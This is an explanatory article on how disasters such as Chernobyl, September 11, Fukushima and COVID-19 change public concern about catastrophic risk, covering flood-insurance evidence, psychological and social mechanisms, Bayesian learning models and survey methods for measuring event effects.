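# How disasters and near misses change public concern about catastrophic risk, and how long the change lasts

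## What does it mean for public concern to rise and fade?

Public concern about a rare danger usually rises after a disaster and later falls. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers at the same time. Anyone who plans for pandemics, reactor accidents or failures of AI systems has to guess how long after such an event people will keep paying for protection against the next one, since protection costs money every year but may be needed only once in a generation.

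Flood insurance purchases in the United States are an unusually clear measure of concern about floods. Standard homeowners' policies exclude flood damage, so owners decide each year whether to buy separate cover from a federal programme. The programme does not charge more for a house because it has flooded, so a jump in purchases after a flood reflects what owners think about floods rather than a change in price. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) tracked purchases across 18 years and 643 floods that led to presidential disaster declarations. Take-up rose by 9% at its peak and then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) used improved estimates for places where cover is voluntary and found a shorter effect. Take-up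 rose by 7% in the year after the disaster, and the increase was gone after five years.

A town's concern can fade in this way even if nobody forgets the flood or changes their mind, because its population may change. Flood insurance take-up fell back faster in communities with growing populations, and Gallagher suggests that newcomers who had never seen the flood were replacing residents who had. A panel survey can distinguish this turnover from a loss of concern among individuals because it questions the same people more than once, unlike a poll that draws a fresh sample each time.

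### The main events

Much of the evidence on larger disasters comes from six events.

- Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979. A reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down and nobody died. The accident was close to a near miss, an event that could have been a disaster but did little or no harm, and it shows how far opinion can move without a death toll.
- Chernobyl, 26 April 1986. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands. Fallout crossed borders, so researchers can compare opinion in many countries.
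- September 11, 2001. Hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, by the count that Gallup (2011) gives. Pollsters had asked about terrorism before the attacks and repeated the questions for two decades.
- The anthrax letters, autumn 2001. Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. A large rise in biodefense spending followed, so the reaction is visible in budgets as well as polls.
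- Fukushima, 11 March 2011. An earthquake and tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing in Japan and caused meltdowns at three reactors. Radiation accounted for almost none of the deaths, yet the accident changed nuclear policy as far away as Germany.
- COVID-19, from December 2019. Johnson, Mayorga and Kim (2023), in *Americans’ COVID-19 risk perceptions and risk perception predictors changed over time*, put US deaths at 541,000 by 24 March 2021. The pandemic lasted for years, which leaves no obvious date from which to start counting the fade.

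### What surveys measure

Everyday talk of "concern" runs together several things that surveys measure with different questions.

Perceived risk is how likely or how harmful a person judges a hazard to be. Johnson and colleagues asked "How much risk does the coronavirus pose to the U.S.?" and offered six answers, from no risk to very high risk. After September 11, Gallup's *Attack on America* asked how likely further terrorist acts were over the next several weeks. Answers can depend on whose risk the question is about. In late February 2020, Johnson and colleagues' respondents rated the risk to the United States at 3.7 out of 6 on average, and the risk to themselves and their families at 2.6.

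Worry is how troubled a person says they are by a hazard. Gallup asks people how worried they are that they or a family member will become a victim of terrorism. The broadest source is the World Risk Poll, which runs every two years and covers both worry and experience of harm (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology*, 2026). Its standard question asks how worried respondents are that each danger on a list could cause them serious harm (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2025).

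*Worry and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) found only a weak correlation between worry and perceived risk, even when both questions concerned the same hazard. Sjöberg suggests that rating a risk calls for an intellectual judgment, while worry is closer to an emotion. A fall in worry is therefore poor evidence that people now think the hazard is less likely, though many reports of polls treat worry and perceived risk as one thing.

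Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind. Since the 1930s, American pollsters have measured it with one open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?"

Support for preparedness is approval of laws, spending or restrictions meant to prevent or limit a future disaster. In *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) asked a national sample how much effort the federal government should put into serious problems that the world will face if nothing is done to stop them. In November 2009, 76% answered "a great deal" or "a lot". Respondents weren't told of any cost, so the figure probably overstates support for measures they would have to pay for.

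Protective behaviour is what people do to reduce their own exposure to a risk. Polls usually measure it by asking people about it. In Gallup's *Terrorism*, a collection of its long-running poll results, 43% of Americans said a few days after September 11 that they were less willing to fly, and 26% said so in 2021. Insurance records are better evidence because they show what people bought.

### Why a feared hazard drops off the list of top problems

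A hazard can disappear from answers to the "most important problem" question while people still fear it. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, explains that an issue can be important to someone without currently being a problem, as national defence is in a secure country. Wlezien treats the importance of a problem as the weight a person gives the issue multiplied by the gap between what the person wants and what they are getting. The *most* important problem is the issue with the largest product.

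Suppose a voter gives terrorism a weight of 0.5 and a gap of 6, for a score of 3.0, and gives the economy a weight of 0.4 and a gap of 5, for a score of 2.0. The voter names terrorism as the most important problem. If a recession then widens the economic gap to 9, the economy scores 3.6 and the voter names it instead, even though their view of terrorism hasn't changed. Real answers behave at least partly in this way. In Gallup data from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that people mentioned the economy more when economic indicators worsened, and over the longer period from 1945, mentions of foreign affairs tended to fall as economic ones rose. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does little to solve this, because Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two wordings got very similar answers.

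Different measures of public concern can give very different results at the same time. In June 2009, according to Gallup's *Americans’ Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low* (2009), 1% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem, 36% were very or somewhat worried that it would reach them or their family, and 83% thought the country still needed the security measures it had adopted after September 11. The country was in a deep recession, and roughly half of respondents in other polls that year named the economy or unemployment as the top problem. But the economy does not fully explain the 1% figure, because mentions of terrorism had already been in single digits since November 2006.

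The word "today" in the standard question also makes people less likely to name rare catastrophes, which mostly lie in the future. In September 2009, Yeager and colleagues asked random groups of Americans differently worded questions. When the question was about the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment and 2% named terrorism. When it was about the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody acted, the shares were 25% and 10%. Each group had only 211 to 237 people, but two further experiments reproduced the result for the environment.

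COVID-19 provided another test of whether a new threat reduces concern about an old one. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

### A simple model of the fade

A short formula makes it possible to say exactly what has faded:

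C(t) = B + L + T·exp(−t/τ)

Here C(t) is the level of one measure, such as the percentage of people who worry about a hazard, t years after the event. B is the baseline, the level before the event. Excess concern is everything above B. It has a lasting part, L, and a temporary part, T, which shrinks towards zero at a pace set by the time constant τ. The half-life is the time the temporary part takes to fall by half. Solving exp(−t/τ) = ½ for t gives a half-life of τ·ln 2, or about 0.69τ. Once the temporary part has nearly disappeared, concern stays at about B + L, which is called a plateau if L is greater than zero.

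In an invented example, 20% of people worry about a hazard before a disaster and 60% do just afterwards. Of the 40 extra percentage points, 10 last and 30 fade with a half-life of one year (a time constant τ of about 1.44 years). After a year, the temporary part has fallen to 15 points, so 45% of people worry.

An analyst who sees only the 20%, the 60% and the 45%, and assumes that L is zero, will instead conclude that all 40 points are fading and that they shrank to 25 in a year. That gives a half-life of ln 2 / ln 1.6, or about 1.5 years.

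| Years after the event | Actual level (L = 10) | Forecast with L set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| 5 | 30.9% | 23.8% |
| 10 | 30.0% | 20.4% |

The analyst's half-life is too long, and the forecast is too low. The forecast puts concern back at the baseline by the tenth year, but 50% more people are still worried then than before the disaster. The estimated half-life also depends on the date of the follow-up survey. If the analyst had used the peak and the tenth-year figure, it would have been five years. An estimated half-life that keeps growing as the follow-up lengthens suggests that part of the concern is not fading, or is fading much more slowly than the rest.

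Some published models leave out L, the lasting part of concern. *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters* (Barendrecht, Viglione and colleagues, 2019) models two centuries of floods in Dresden. In its equations, the share of households aware of flood risk jumps when a flood causes losses and then decays exponentially towards zero. Preparedness, the share of possible precautions that households have taken, decays in the same way at its own rate. A model without L can fit lasting concern only by slowing the decay, so some of what looks like slow forgetting may be concern that does not fade at all. The awareness data are also limited to telephone surveys after three floods, which covered 300, 21 and 117 households.

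Surveys that begin after a disaster can show where concern settles, but they don't measure the baseline, so they cannot divide that level into B and L. Barendrecht and colleagues note that few studies include a survey before a flood and several after it.

### Return, plateau or growth

Concern can return fully to its baseline, as flood insurance purchases did, and it can do so quickly even among people who lived through the event. CARISMAND's *Disaster events lower levels of optimism* (2018), a summary of earlier research, describes students who experienced the 1989 California earthquake. Immediately afterwards, they showed no optimism bias, the belief that misfortune is more likely to happen to other people. Within three months, nearly all of them showed it again about earthquakes.

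Concern can also settle on a plateau above its earlier level. Worry about terrorism may be an example. In Gallup's polls, it stood at 24% in April 2000 and 36% in August 2021. But it was already at 35% in April 1996, so whether there is a plateau depends on which poll is used as the baseline.

Concern can also keep growing, usually because the hazard does. Johnson and colleagues surveyed an online panel of Americans six times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Average perceived risk to oneself and one's family rose from 2.6 out of 6 in late February 2020 to 3.3 about two months later and 3.6 in early 2021, then fell to 3.3 that spring, after vaccination had begun. The decay formula does not describe the first year of such an event.

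A plateau in concern and a very slow decline look alike in a short series of measurements. *The universal decay of collective memory and attention* (Candia, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues) found that attention to songs, films, biographies, academic papers and patents decays at two speeds, one fast and one slow. Fear of disasters may not follow this pattern, but if it does, the slow decline would look permanent in a few years of polling. The longest record comes from the Czech lands, where *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) examined 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries that included seven extreme floods. For about 25 years after a great flood, people founded new settlements higher above the water, so a record of only the first 20 years would have made the change look lasting. The next generation moved back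 down towards the river, perhaps because the witnesses had died or because living near water was worth the risk.

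## Why does a disaster raise concern, and why does the concern fall again?

The Czech settlers' return to the river could reflect either forgetting or a deliberate choice. Most declines in concern are ambiguous in the same way, because several mechanisms can produce a similar curve. How long concern lasts, and whether any of it remains, should depend on the mechanism.

### Vivid memories

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic in 1973. In one of their experiments, they played a recording of paired personality traits. Some pairs went together naturally, such as "kind" and "honest", while others, such as "lucky" and "discreet", did not. When listeners later saw the first trait of a pair, they recalled its partner 41% of the time for the natural pairs and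 19% for the rest. Another group of listeners thought the natural pairs had come up more often, although both kinds had come up equally often.

A disaster gives people an example that is easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that many readers will have felt a "temporary rise" in the apparent chance of an accident after passing an overturned car. They appeal to common experience rather than measurement, and they don't say how long the rise lasts. But if people judge risk by how easily they can recall examples (the availability heuristic), concern should fade with the memory rather than settle at a higher level, unless anniversaries, trials or films keep reminding people of the event.

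A recent disaster may also limit what people worry about. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that recent floods seemed to set an upper bound on the losses that people on flood plains thought worth considering. If so, a disaster makes people prepare for a repeat but not for anything worse.

### Dread and warning signals

A reactor accident that kills nobody can alarm people more than a train crash that kills dozens, and availability doesn't explain why. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate long lists of hazards, and found that perceived risk depended heavily on dread. People dread hazards that they feel they cannot control and that could kill many at once. Because dread depends on the kind of hazard, most of it exists before any accident happens. It helps predict which hazards will cause alarm, but is of little use in predicting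 how fast the alarm will fade.

Slovic's idea of signal value is more useful for explaining how long concern lasts. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued that no formula based on the number of deaths can capture an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. People learn little from a train wreck because they think they understand the system, but an accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory may suggest that nobody fully understands or controls the technology, and that worse could follow. On this account, concern should last until people get a convincing answer to the question the accident raised. Finding and fixing the fault could end the concern quickly, while a second similar accident could make it permanent.

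### What other people add

Most people learn about disasters from others. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, set out how this can enlarge or shrink a risk in the public mind:

1. An event produces information, such as a news report or a scientist's estimate of the danger.
2. Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends select some of this information, interpret it and pass it on. Heavy coverage, drama and open disputes between experts all tend to increase concern.
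3. People respond, for instance by avoiding a product or demanding new rules.
4. Their responses have further effects on property values, insurance costs, regulation and trust. Other people notice these effects and respond in turn.

One of their examples is a Swiss recall of 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers at first welcomed their rivals' trouble, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%. The same process can also reduce concern. Kasperson and colleagues note that the public took little interest in indoor radon and driving without seat belts, although both are well-documented dangers.

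Amplified concern can outlast the news coverage, because its further effects include lasting attitudes and new regulations. But Kasperson and colleagues didn't estimate how long it lasts, and said that the durability of stigma still needed research. They called their scheme a "fledgling conceptual framework". It is hard to test because it can explain either an overreaction or an underreaction after the fact.

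*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how alarm about a hazard can spread in a cascade. Some people express alarm, and others take this as evidence that the hazard is serious or join in because doubting the danger would make them look callous or ignorant. Each new expression of alarm makes the hazard easier to bring to mind, which convinces more people. Activists and politicians can start or strengthen a cascade on purpose. Concern of this kind can grow long after the event, but it may also be fragile. People who are worried mainly because others seem worried have a reason to stop when the others do, and people who kept their doubts private may voice them once somebody respected does.

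Mueller (2018), in *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat in International Politics*, doubts that leaders and journalists can easily create fear. Americans came to fear terrorism but largely ignored warnings about genetically modified food. Mueller also cites the Ethiopian famine of the 1980s, which the American media were reluctant to cover because earlier reports had stirred little interest. NBC ran a three-day series anyway in October 1984, and its competitors followed only after viewers responded strongly. This is good evidence that nobody planned the reaction, but weaker evidence against cascades, because a cascade would also produce a rush of coverage like the one that followed. Mueller's account also predicts that a fear will fade slowly once the public has adopted it, because politicians and the media then gain more by catering to it than by trying to reduce it.

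In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" that he expected most domestic problems to follow. At first, experts know about a problem but the public pays little attention. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with confidence that the problem can be solved quickly. Later, people realise what a solution would require of them. Some become discouraged or bored, and a newer issue takes the problem's place. Jarić (2023) notes that researchers have since documented short-lived public attention to many issues, including climate change and environmental disasters. In Downs's account, though, attention stays somewhat above its old level, although fear does not necessarily do the same. Agencies and programmes set up during the period of enthusiasm also often survive.

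### What a perfect learner would do

Despite these mechanisms, the public may be right to become more concerned after a disaster, because a disaster is evidence about the risk. Bayesian learning, the standard mathematical account of how to revise a belief, gives a benchmark for how large the revision should be and how long it should last.

Suppose that a town keeps a record of whether it floods each year. In the version of the model that Gallagher uses, a resident's estimate of the yearly chance of a flood is

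(S + α) / (t + α + β)

Here S is the number of floods in a record of t years. The numbers α and β represent what the resident believed before seeing the record, as if they had already seen α years with a flood and β years without one. If α = 1 and β = 19, the resident's initial guess is one flood in 20 years. After 80 years with four floods, the estimate is 5/100, or 5%.

If two towns share this history and one floods in the 81st year, its residents raise their estimate to 6/101, or 5.9%. In the dry town, the estimate slips to 5/101, or just under 5%, so the flood has added about one percentage point. If both towns then stay dry for ten years, the estimates fall to 6/111 and 5/111, which are still 0.9 points apart. For a perfect learner with a long record, one flood has a small effect on the estimate, and nearly all of that effect remains ten years later.

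A resident who forgets reacts very differently to a new flood. Gallagher models forgetting by multiplying a past year's weight by a number δ for each year since. If δ is 0.9, last year counts for 90% as much as this year, and a year ten years back counts for 35%. The resident is then in effect using only about ten years of the official record, however long it is. One new flood is a large part of such a short record, so the resident's estimate of flood risk jumps, then falls again as that flood's weight shrinks.

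| Years since the flood | Extra perceived chance, full memory | Extra perceived chance, δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 points | 3.33 points |
| 5 | 0.94 points | 1.97 points |
| 10 | 0.90 points | 1.16 points |
| 20 | 0.83 points | 0.41 points |

Each figure is the difference between the flooded town and an otherwise identical town that did not flood. The forgetful residents react more than three times as strongly at first, but after 20 years they retain less of what they learned from the flood than the perfect learners do.

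Estimates of risk can also jump without any forgetting when a technology is new, because there is no long record to weigh against the latest event. If the same initial guess of one in 20 applied to a type of machine in its first year of use, a single accident would raise the estimate to 2/21, or 9.5%, compared with 4.8% without the accident. After ten more years without an accident, the gap would shrink from 4.8 points to 3.2 because there would be more evidence. A sharp rise and a partial fall can therefore both be reasonable when people know little to begin with, but they are much harder to justify for floods, which have decades of records.

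### What flood insurance records show

Gallagher's study of American flood insurance, which found that purchases rose after floods and returned to their old level within about a decade, also tested these two kinds of learner. The main analysis covered 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007. For each year before and after a flood, Gallagher compared the number of policies per person with the number in the year just before the flood, adjusting for permanent differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. This method assumes that the timing of floods is otherwise random. Purchases showed no trend in the years before floods, which supports the assumption.

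Insurance take-up was 8% higher in the year of the flood and peaked at 9% higher a year later. These are proportional increases, so a town with 100 policies would have had 109 at the peak. Most people who had no insurance before the flood still had none after it.

Gallagher then calculated how residents' beliefs would have changed if they had learned fully from every flood in their county since 1958. The calculation gave a smaller jump and a slower decline than actually occurred. In every version of the model that fitted acceptably, the best fit gave older floods less weight. Careful learning also doesn't easily explain why cheap and expensive floods produced almost the same response, or why communities that flooded repeatedly went through the same rise and fall each time.

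Television seems to have mattered more than geography. Communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one bought about 3% more flood insurance, a third of the increase in the flooded places. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference, even though the market around Minneapolis, for example, stretches for more than 400 miles. It also made no difference whether the flooded county had a flood history similar to the viewers' own, although a flood in a similar county should be better evidence of their own risk. This looks more like availability, where people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, than like learning.

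Insurance take-up may have fallen without anyone forgetting the floods. The data count policies in each community and do not follow individual owners. Gallagher also tried a model in which nobody forgets, but newcomers know only about floods since they arrived. With an average of 5.5% of a county's residents arriving each year, many versions of this model also fitted the data. Direct evidence on the role of newcomers is mixed. The faster fall in growing communities supports it, but counties with many new arrivals did not differ reliably from those with few. Long-standing residents may also remember old floods but wrongly think those floods are no longer relevant.

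House prices near a cancer cluster, by contrast, did fit the perfect-learning model in earlier research by the economist Lucas Davis. Gallagher (2014) points out that all the cancer cases occurred within three years, while floods are spread over decades. People may learn well when evidence arrives close together but badly when it arrives once in a generation, as it does for most catastrophes.

### Is there a finite pool of worry?

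Concern about one hazard might also fall because people start worrying about another. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber helped develop, is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat means worrying less about others. If this is right, concern after a disaster should last until the next crisis, and could return once that crisis is over.

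*The Effects of the Passage of Time from the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake* (Nakayachi and Nagaya, 2016) compared national surveys from before and after the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident that struck Japan in March 2011. The surveys took place in January 2008, January 2012 and February 2015. Each drew a new random sample, and between 1,073 and 1,192 adults took part each time. They rated their anxiety about 51 hazards from 0 (none) to 5 (great).

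| Hazard | 2008 | 2012 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earthquake | 3.99 | 4.24 | 4.00 |
| Nuclear plant accident | 3.34 | 4.10 | 3.64 |
| Global warming | 3.98 | 3.58 | 3.51 |
| New infectious disease | 3.76 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| Agrochemicals | 3.43 | 2.94 | 2.86 |
| Terrorism | 3.20 | 2.91 | 3.60 |

After the disaster, anxiety about earthquakes rose and then returned to its baseline. Anxiety about nuclear accidents rose three times as much, and about two-fifths of that increase remained in 2015. Earthquakes were already the most feared hazard on the list in 2008, so another one gave Japanese people little reason to change their view of earthquake risk. The nuclear accident gave them far more reason to change their view of nuclear risk.

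The rest of the list only partly supports a finite pool. Between 2008 and 2012, anxiety fell significantly for 27 other hazards, many related to food, pollution or medicine, and rose for only one, a crisis in the national pension plan. But if anxiety about earthquakes and nuclear accidents had displaced these worries, they should have returned when it fell again, and only worries about terrorism and plane crashes did. Nakayachi and Nagaya had predicted this. They argue that a shock can displace other worries suddenly, but that calm returns too slowly to have a comparable effect in reverse. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to test.

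The three significant increases between 2008 and 2012 also add up to only 1.2 points on the scale, while the 27 decreases add up to about 7.5. The list of hazards is somewhat arbitrary, so the totals need not balance exactly, but a gap this wide suggests that something else was lowering anxiety. The first two surveys were four years apart, with a global financial crisis in between, and no survey took place just before the earthquake. Anxiety about oil running out fell in both periods, which is consistent with a separate downward trend.

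COVID-19 made better tests possible. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, questioned the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, they rated climate change as serious as before. The fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. Climate protests and wildfires between the two surveys might have hidden a small displacement effect, though people who had heard about them didn't change their views more than others. The questions were about how serious climate change is, which is closer to perceived risk than to worry, but Sisco and colleagues did ask about worry and found no drop.

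What people talked about changed much more. Evensen and colleagues found that the word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets with a location in the year before the pandemic took hold, and in 0.064% over the following six months. Another Twitter study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022), found that tweets about climate change became less negative, fearful and angry as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. The researchers interpreted this as support for the finite pool of worry. Tweets are weak evidence for that, because they show what people chose to post, and the people who kept posting about climate change during the pandemic may not have been typical. Together, the results fit what Sisco and colleagues call a finite pool of attention. A new crisis should therefore quickly make people pay less attention to an old hazard, while their worry about it may hardly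 change.

### What might make concern last

The mechanisms imply that concern should fade more slowly under four conditions. These are predictions, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

Repeated events should keep concern high, but only if they come close together. Suppose each event adds the same amount of concern, and half of any concern fades every two years. If an event happens every two years, the concern remaining when the second event arrives is half of what one event adds. It is three-quarters when the third arrives, and nearly the full amount after several more. If an event happens every ten years, only about 3% remains when the next one arrives. The repeated rise and fall in Gallagher's flooded communities resembles the ten-year case.

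People who were personally exposed to a disaster can be expected to stay concerned longer than people who watched it on television. Flooded communities kept their extra insurance for about nine years, while communities in the same television market that did not flood kept theirs for about six. Experience can also reassure people. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of driving, and some people may conclude from a narrowly avoided accident that the system is safe.

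Fear of a human enemy may last longer than fear of a natural hazard. A year without a flood is some evidence that floods are rare, but a year without an attack may only mean that the attackers are still preparing. In the Japanese surveys, anxiety about terrorism rose by 0.7 points between 2012 and 2015, nearly three times the rise in anxiety about earthquakes after the 2011 disaster. The 2015 survey took place almost immediately after Islamic State killed two Japanese hostages, so it measures the strength of the reaction but not how long it lasted.

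Political conflict could preserve concern by tying it to group loyalties. Kasperson and colleagues expected that once a risk divides political camps, people will interpret new information to fit their side. That should make concern last in the camp that demands action and indifference last in the other, so average national concern could stay flat while the two sides move apart.

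## How can researchers tell what a disaster did to attitudes?

The Japanese surveys from before and after Fukushima cannot show how much of each change in anxiety the accident caused, because they were four years apart and other events in between could also have affected anxiety.

To measure what a disaster did, researchers need to know how people would have answered if it had not happened. They can't observe that, so they use a substitute, usually the answers people gave earlier or the answers of people somewhere else. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, work out what can go wrong when the substitute is an earlier poll. The difference between the two polls is the sum of:

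- the effect of the event
- differences between the people who answered each poll
- anything else that changed between the polls
- anticipation, if people had begun to react before the event happened
- changes in how truthfully or carefully people answered.

Suppose worry about a hazard rises from 40% to 55% after a disaster, but 3 points of the rise come from the later poll reaching more habitual worriers and 4 from an unrelated scare. The disaster then raised worry by 8 points, not 15. Anticipation should matter little for an earthquake, but it can matter for a pandemic, because people may watch it approach for weeks and start worrying before it arrives. The event can also change how people answer survey questions. Bertoli and colleagues cite evidence that violent events make people more inclined to give socially acceptable replies.

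### Fresh samples and panels

Most long-running polls are repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters survey a new sample each time. Researchers estimate an event's effect by subtracting the average answer before it from the average answer afterwards. This estimate is correct only if both samples contain the same kinds of people and nothing else changed opinion in the meantime. Many earlier polls help because analysts can project the old trend forward and measure how far the later answers depart from it. Statisticians call this an interrupted time series.

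Pollsters often try to make samples comparable by setting quotas for age, sex or education. Bertoli and colleagues show that quotas can make the estimate worse, for example when the people they exclude would have offset an error among those who remain. A better method is the rolling cross-section, in which the pollster contacts a new random group every day. The date of contact is then random, but the date of response is not completely random, because some people answer only when they have time or when the news has caught their interest.

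A panel survey avoids much of this problem by questioning the same people each time and averaging the changes in their answers. But some members drop out, and if the most frightened ones leave, average worry will seem to fade even if nobody has calmed down. Answering the first survey can also change people's answers to the second, which researchers call panel conditioning. Some members start thinking about a subject they had ignored, while others just repeat what they said last time. If a fifth of members repeat their earlier answers, a true average rise of 5 points will look like 4. Longer gaps between surveys reduce conditioning but give other events more time to affect the answers.

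Bertoli and colleagues propose giving each person two different surveys in random order, one before the event and one after, so that nobody answers the same questions twice. But researchers have to know the date of the event in advance, so they can't use this design to study disasters.

### Comparing places

Difference-in-differences is a way of removing changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers take the change in a place that the disaster affected and subtract the change in a place that it did not:

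effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

In a hypothetical example, a chemical plant explodes, and pollsters ask people near the plant and people in a distant region whether they worry about industrial accidents.

| | Year before | One month after | Three years after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried, near the plant | 30% | 52% | 40% |
| Worried, distant region | 25% | 33% | 31% |
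| Rise near the plant | | 22 points | 10 points |
| Rise in the distant region | | 8 points | 6 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | 14 points | 4 points |

Worry near the plant rose by 22 points in the first month, but it rose by 8 in the distant region too, so the estimated effect is 14 points. Three years later, the estimated effect is 4 points. These estimates assume that without the explosion, worry would have changed by the same amount in both regions, even if it started at different levels. Researchers usually check this assumption against several earlier polls. If worry near the plant had already been rising by 3 points more than in the distant region over a similar period, the first estimate should be closer to 11.

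The comparison also requires that the disaster not affect the distant region, but a famous disaster usually does. People there may have watched the explosion on television. If 5 of their 8 extra points came from the explosion, its full effect near the plant was 19 points, and the 14-point estimate measures only the additional effect of living close by. In Gallagher's flood study, insurance purchases also rose in towns that stayed dry but had local television coverage of the flood. Comparisons between countries, which researchers have used to study Fukushima, have the same problem when people around the world follow the disaster.

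### Surveys that an event interrupts

Large surveys take so long that a disaster sometimes happens while one is under way. According to Pew Research Center's *When the unexpected happens, what's a survey researcher to do?*, fieldwork for its Global Attitudes Survey can take more than eight weeks in some locations. The disaster divides respondents into those interviewed before it and those interviewed after it, and nobody planned who would be in which group. This is a natural experiment, a study that compares groups formed by an event outside the researcher's control.

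Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2019) named the method in *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* and set out when it works. The estimate is the average answer of people interviewed after the event minus the average answer of those interviewed before it. The two groups are interviewed only days or weeks apart, so other things have less time to change than between two annual polls. The method depends on three assumptions.

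**The event is unexpected.** If people see it coming, they may change their views beforehand or put off the interview until it is over. *Unexpected events and causal inference*, a post on the political scientist Erik Gahner Larsen's blog, reviews 206 studies that used the method and counts 49 whose events were expected, including Ramadan and International Women's Day. Of the 65 studies of terrorist attacks, 64 met the condition. But attackers choose the date, and may choose it because of the political mood.

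Comparing attitudes before and after a disaster shows the disaster's effect only if nothing else explains the difference. The 2016 attack in Nice took place during the Bastille Day celebrations, so a change in French opinion that week could reflect the attack or the holiday. Opinion may also have been drifting before the event. Governments, opposition parties and journalists respond to a disaster, and survey respondents react to them as well as to the disaster itself. The estimate then includes the effect of those responses. Researchers on public concern often want to know this combined effect, but it may not be the same for a similar disaster that leaders handle differently.

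**The timing of an interview must be unrelated to opinion.** This condition is the hardest to satisfy, because interviewers often finish one area before moving to the next and reach some people only after many attempts. In most of the 21 countries that Muñoz and colleagues examined, people who took more attempts to reach were interviewed later. Retired people tend to be at home, so interviewers reach them early. If retired people also worry more, the people interviewed later will look calmer even if the disaster had no effect.

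Some people interviewed after an event may not have heard of it. The estimate is then the effect of being interviewed after the event, which is usually smaller than the effect of knowing about it. The difference hardly matters for a disaster on the scale of September 11, but it could matter a lot for a near miss that got little coverage.

### The Charlie Hebdo attack

On 7 January 2015, two gunmen killed twelve people at the Paris offices of the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Interviewers for the European Social Survey had been working in France since the end of October and continued until early March. Muñoz and colleagues used the survey to test whether the attack made people more satisfied with the government, as often happens when people feel their country is under threat. They measured satisfaction rather than concern, but studying concern would take the same steps.

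In the simple comparison of 1,867 people, satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.88 points (almost half a standard deviation) higher after the attack. But those surveyed after it were also younger, better educated, harder to reach and less likely to have voted for the governing party.

Muñoz and colleagues therefore kept only the 310 people interviewed within 20 days of the attack, which removed most of these differences. They then weighted the earlier group to match the later one in age, education, employment and past voting, and adjusted for region. The estimate rose to 1.07 points. The later group had contained fewer government voters, which would explain why the first estimate was too low.

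They also fitted a model close to what economists call regression discontinuity in time:

Y = a + τT + bd + cTd

Here Y is a person's answer, d is the number of days since the event, and T is 1 for people interviewed afterwards and 0 for everyone else. The model fits one trend line before the event and another after it. The size of the jump between them is τ, and c shows whether the trend changed. In the full sample, satisfaction jumped, and the effect did not change significantly over the following weeks. In the 20-day window, the jump was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard, because 310 people is a small sample for estimating two trend lines and the jump between them.

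A regression discontinuity is convincing only if answers would have changed smoothly around the date of the event had it not happened. Survey answers often don't change smoothly from day to day. Bertoli and colleagues point out that different people answer on weekdays and at weekends, and that respondents and survey firms choose when interviews take place. Concern may also take days to build as the facts come out, and a measure of the jump on the first day would miss the later rise.

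### The recommended checks

Muñoz and colleagues recommend a series of checks, and they counted how many of 44 published studies had used each one.

| Check | What it can reveal | Share of studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjust for differences between the groups | Whether the result depends on who answered | 91% |
| Compare the groups' characteristics | Whether different kinds of people answered before and after | 75% |
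| Try several time windows | Whether the result depends on early or late respondents | 39% |
| Test an outcome the event should not affect | Whether some other event was at work | 30% |
| Look for a trend before the event | Whether opinion was already moving | 25% |
| Test the same dates in other years, or unaffected places | Whether the change is seasonal or worldwide | 20% |
| Analyse refusals and "don't know" answers | Whether the event changed who was willing to answer | 18% |
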